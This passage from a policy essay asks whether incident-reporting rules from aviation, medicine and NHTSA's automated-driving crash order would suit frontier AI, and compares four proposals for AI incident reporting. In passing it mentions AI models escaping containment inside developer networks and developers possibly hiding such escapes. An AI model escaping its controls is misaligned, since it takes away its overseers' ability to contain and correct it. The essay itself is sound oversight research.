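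Separating the effect of reporting rules from that of a regulator's other powers would require a case where the rules changed and the powers stayed the same. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) comes close. Manufacturers certify their own cars instead of getting the agency's approval before sale, but the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021 it used its existing powers to require reports of crashes involving automated driving. Its record since then shows what a reporting duty can add when a regulator can order recalls but does not issue licences.

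### Is frontier AI similar enough?

The best argument that the lessons carry over is that copies of a widely used AI model, like aircraft of the same type, share the same faults, so one well-documented report can justify fixing all of them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can change every copy at once, which no airline can do with its aircraft. The argument fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't get the copies back.

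The small number of frontier developers also helps, since officials could read every report. But it makes voluntary reporting harder, because removing a company's name from a report would not conceal its identity, whereas NASA can conceal a pilot's. Wei and Heim list further differences from aviation. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing technical details, and the FAA runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The FAA also cooperates closely with airlines, and AI officials who did the same with developers would raise fears of regulatory capture.

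Models also change much faster than reactors or aircraft. A developer might replace its main model several times in the time the NRC took to grade the Arkansas accident, so a report about one model's behaviour can go out of date quickly. A report about a leaky sandbox or an alarm that nobody read stays useful for longer, because developers use much the same controls around each new model. Wei and Heim add that unsafe behaviour is a matter of probability and is harder to remove from a model than a security flaw is to patch.

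Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, before the model was on sale. Drug reporting rules also apply before sale. Under 21 CFR 312.32, a company testing an unapproved drug on people must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected suspected reaction within 15 days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can then stop the trial. It has that power because the company needed its permission to start, but nobody needs permission to start training a model.

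Another worry is that AI may fail in ways nobody has thought to list. Older rules compare events with what a drug's label or a reactor's safety analysis already covers. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an equivalent for AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose extreme risks. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would be a reportable incident, even if it caused no harm.

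Military secrecy is harder to deal with. The NRC does not license the Navy's reactors, and the Army's helicopter data never reached the people who might have noticed the danger near Reagan airport. The gap is tolerable for reactors because the Navy's designs differ from civilian ones. But the armed forces may use nearly the same AI model as the public. A failure in classified work could then reveal a fault that millions of civilian copies share, and a state office would have no right to know about it.

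Frontier AI is thus most like the older industries when a developer sells access to a model it runs itself, and least like them in training and classified use.

### The Standing General Order on automated driving

Automated driving is a useful test of the third premise because, like frontier AI, it involves learned software that its makers update remotely and that can fail in ways nobody predicted. The selection objection also applies to it, since people cite it partly because it led to investigations.

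On 29 June 2021 NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing operators, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving, as in a robotaxi, and *Level 2* systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency's earlier data were inadequate because carmakers reported only quarterly, only when somebody had claimed a defect, and without showing whether automation was on.

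NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, avoids several weaknesses of the state AI laws:

- A company must report a crash that meets the criteria if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Nobody has to decide whether the system was at fault.
- The deadline runs from the moment the company has "notice", which includes a press story or a customer's allegation, even if the company hasn't verified it.
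- Prototypes count if they are on public roads.
- A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series.

NHTSA also publishes most of the contents every month, though companies can ask it to withhold three items, including the narrative.

#### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the next day but left the dragging out of the written report it had to file within a day, according to its later consent order with the agency.

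California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away Cruise's driverless licence, and a month after the crash Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and amended four earlier reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the agency a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA required Cruise to report its miles travelled, number of cars in operation and software updates, according to GM Authority (2024).

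The report probably prompted little regulatory action, since the crash was public and NHTSA had the video. The case is better evidence that regulators should check reports and punish omissions. The state agency that had issued Cruise's licence took the action that hurt the company most, which supports the sceptic's point about permissions.

#### Tesla

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Nearly all of these crashes happened before the order made crash reporting compulsory, so the order did not start the investigation, but investigators later examined many crashes reported under it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites more than 736 reported crashes linked to Autopilot, with a steep rise between 2019 and 2023. Some of that rise must come from the order, which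 took effect halfway through the period.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Because crashes continued, NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 to check whether the update had worked. The recall came 28 months after the first investigation began, which is slow compared with the Boeing 787 grounding, but it still forced a change to an AI product that no regulator had licensed.

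The clearest example of reports triggering action came in October 2024, when NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with "Full Self-Driving" software, a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA cited four reports filed under the order, all describing crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The reports allowed officials to connect crashes in different places that seemed to involve the same fault.

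The agency has also used the order to check companies' reporting. In August 2025 it began an audit of Tesla after receiving reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes the newest case, an investigation into driving software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. It is unclear whether the order contributed to that investigation.

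#### Amendments and current state

NHTSA kept the order under the second Trump administration but eased the reporting duties. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions public speculation, when the administration began, that the agency would repeal it. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious robotaxi crashes go into monthly reports, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing, or confirm each month that they have nothing to report.

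The current order lasts until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office for clearance to collect the reports for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension, though many proposed changes. The agency did not change the requirements.

#### How far the test goes

Automated driving shows that a reporting duty can work for fast-changing AI software. Companies filed reports, and NHTSA found at least one pattern in them and acted on it. But a car crash is easier to discover than most AI incidents. It leaves damaged property, and often an injured person and a police record, so a company that hides one runs a much greater risk of being caught than a developer that hides a model's escape inside its own network.

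The order also covers only crashes on public roads, so a prototype that hits a barrier on a private test track is not reportable. OpenAI's proposal for widening SB 53 has a similar limit, so it would not cover contained escapes, which might give the earliest warning.

Crash reports also miss dangers that don't end in a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to driverless-car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The agency can investigate such events, but its crash-reporting order does not require companies to report them.

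The order's reports also don't show crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to say how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. It adds that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival that learns of them only from customer complaints. Similarly, an AI developer that searches its logs carefully would report more incidents than one that doesn't, and would seem more dangerous.

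NHTSA has found one way to regulate a product that keeps changing. In July 2026 it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to sell rides in cars that don't meet eight federal standards. As a condition, the agency can issue "Operational Authorizations" and update and expand them as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). No frontier AI regulator has a permission it can adjust like this as evidence arrives.

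### What the main studies recommend

Four studies draw on other industries or recent incidents to propose rules for AI. All four would make some reporting compulsory, but they differ on how much and on what officials should be able to do after a report is made.

| Study | What companies would report | Who would investigate | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents that regulations specify, with voluntary and public reporting for the rest | A new independent agency | Safety recommendations based on its findings |
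| Wei and Heim | Severe incidents, with mainly voluntary channels for near misses | Depends on the purpose of the system | Sharing lessons, or audits and penalties, depending on the purpose |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case, within 24 hours | A government agency with access to the model | Improvements that the agency can require of every relevant developer |
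| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use | Independent investigators, for serious events | Plans to fix failures, checks on them, and lessons for the industry |

Ortega and GovAI differ partly because of their scope. Ortega considers only extreme threats from publicly released systems, so the proposal would not clearly cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega does note that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use. GovAI, which published after that break-in, puts training and testing near the top of its list.

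The studies disagree most about near misses. GovAI would make reporting them compulsory, and Ortega would require it whenever a near miss undermined a safety claim. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and find a consensus that companies and staff should not be penalized for reporting their own. They also argue that near misses matter because they are so common, citing an estimate from medicine that they happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. Compulsory reporting can work, as nuclear plants show, but only when a regulator defines precisely which near misses count. For AI, a definition based on breached controls would be easier to apply than one based on how bad things might have become.

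Wei and Heim also doubt that one system can be used both to learn from incidents and to punish, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary, just as ASRS is separate from FAA enforcement. Ortega would have one agency receive reports, investigate and order changes. This would address regulators' lack of power over AI developers, but companies would be less willing to volunteer information they could legally withhold. GovAI's proposed safe harbour is meant to limit that effect.

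Dixon and Frase put more weight on who else can report. Their system would take reports from the public, because companies do not see every harm and may not admit to those they do see. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where the FAA learns of an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife and supplements its main reporting system with at least ten other sources. Hugging Face played a similar role in July 2026, although its account had no special legal standing.

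### Burden, defensive reporting and early thresholds

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours and $2.4 million in labour. Spread over about 110 companies, that is roughly $22,000 each, which a frontier AI developer would hardly notice. The burden on the regulator may matter more, because it would receive about 37 reports every working day. AI developers could also face overlapping rules. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity, which has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, as a warning.

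Sceptics have a good point about short deadlines. Companies told NHTSA that the one-day rule forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. The agency admitted that it often took several days to follow up, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. A short deadline is justified only if somebody is ready to act on the report. Ortega's 24-hour deadline could make sense because the agency receiving the reports would coordinate an emergency response, but California's emergency office has no power to make a developer contain an incident.

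Reporting duties can also make companies more guarded. According to Wei and Heim, when NHTSA's requirements for defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problems the agency had identified. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records. In a survey Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But full immunity would also have protected Cruise when it failed to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so any protection should depend on the report being complete.

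Ortega's definition of an incident could create a similar problem. If developers must report only events that weaken a written claim, they have a reason to claim as little as possible. An agency would have to reject cases in which the developer claimed too little, as the FDA can refuse a label that leaves out a known risk.

The last objection is that lawmakers are fixing thresholds before anyone knows what a serious AI incident looks like. Wei and Heim say it is unclear which way of defining incidents suits AI. They do not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better. California's threshold supports the objection, because within a year of the law's passage it had excluded the best-known incident so far. But if a threshold is too low, officials might spend their time on trivial escapes and miss a pattern of dangerous advice.

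The objection is stronger against thresholds written into a statute than against reporting in general. NHTSA set its criteria in a time-limited order, which it has amended three times without waiting for Congress. New York's financial regulator, which can write rules, will have some of that freedom. But a new administration can weaken or drop an order as easily as improve it, as the rumours of 2025 showed.

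An AI regulator that collected no reports until experts agreed on a definition would have no record of which kinds were useful. NHTSA had almost four years of reports when it narrowed its criteria in 2025, and could see from them which kinds had helped its investigators.
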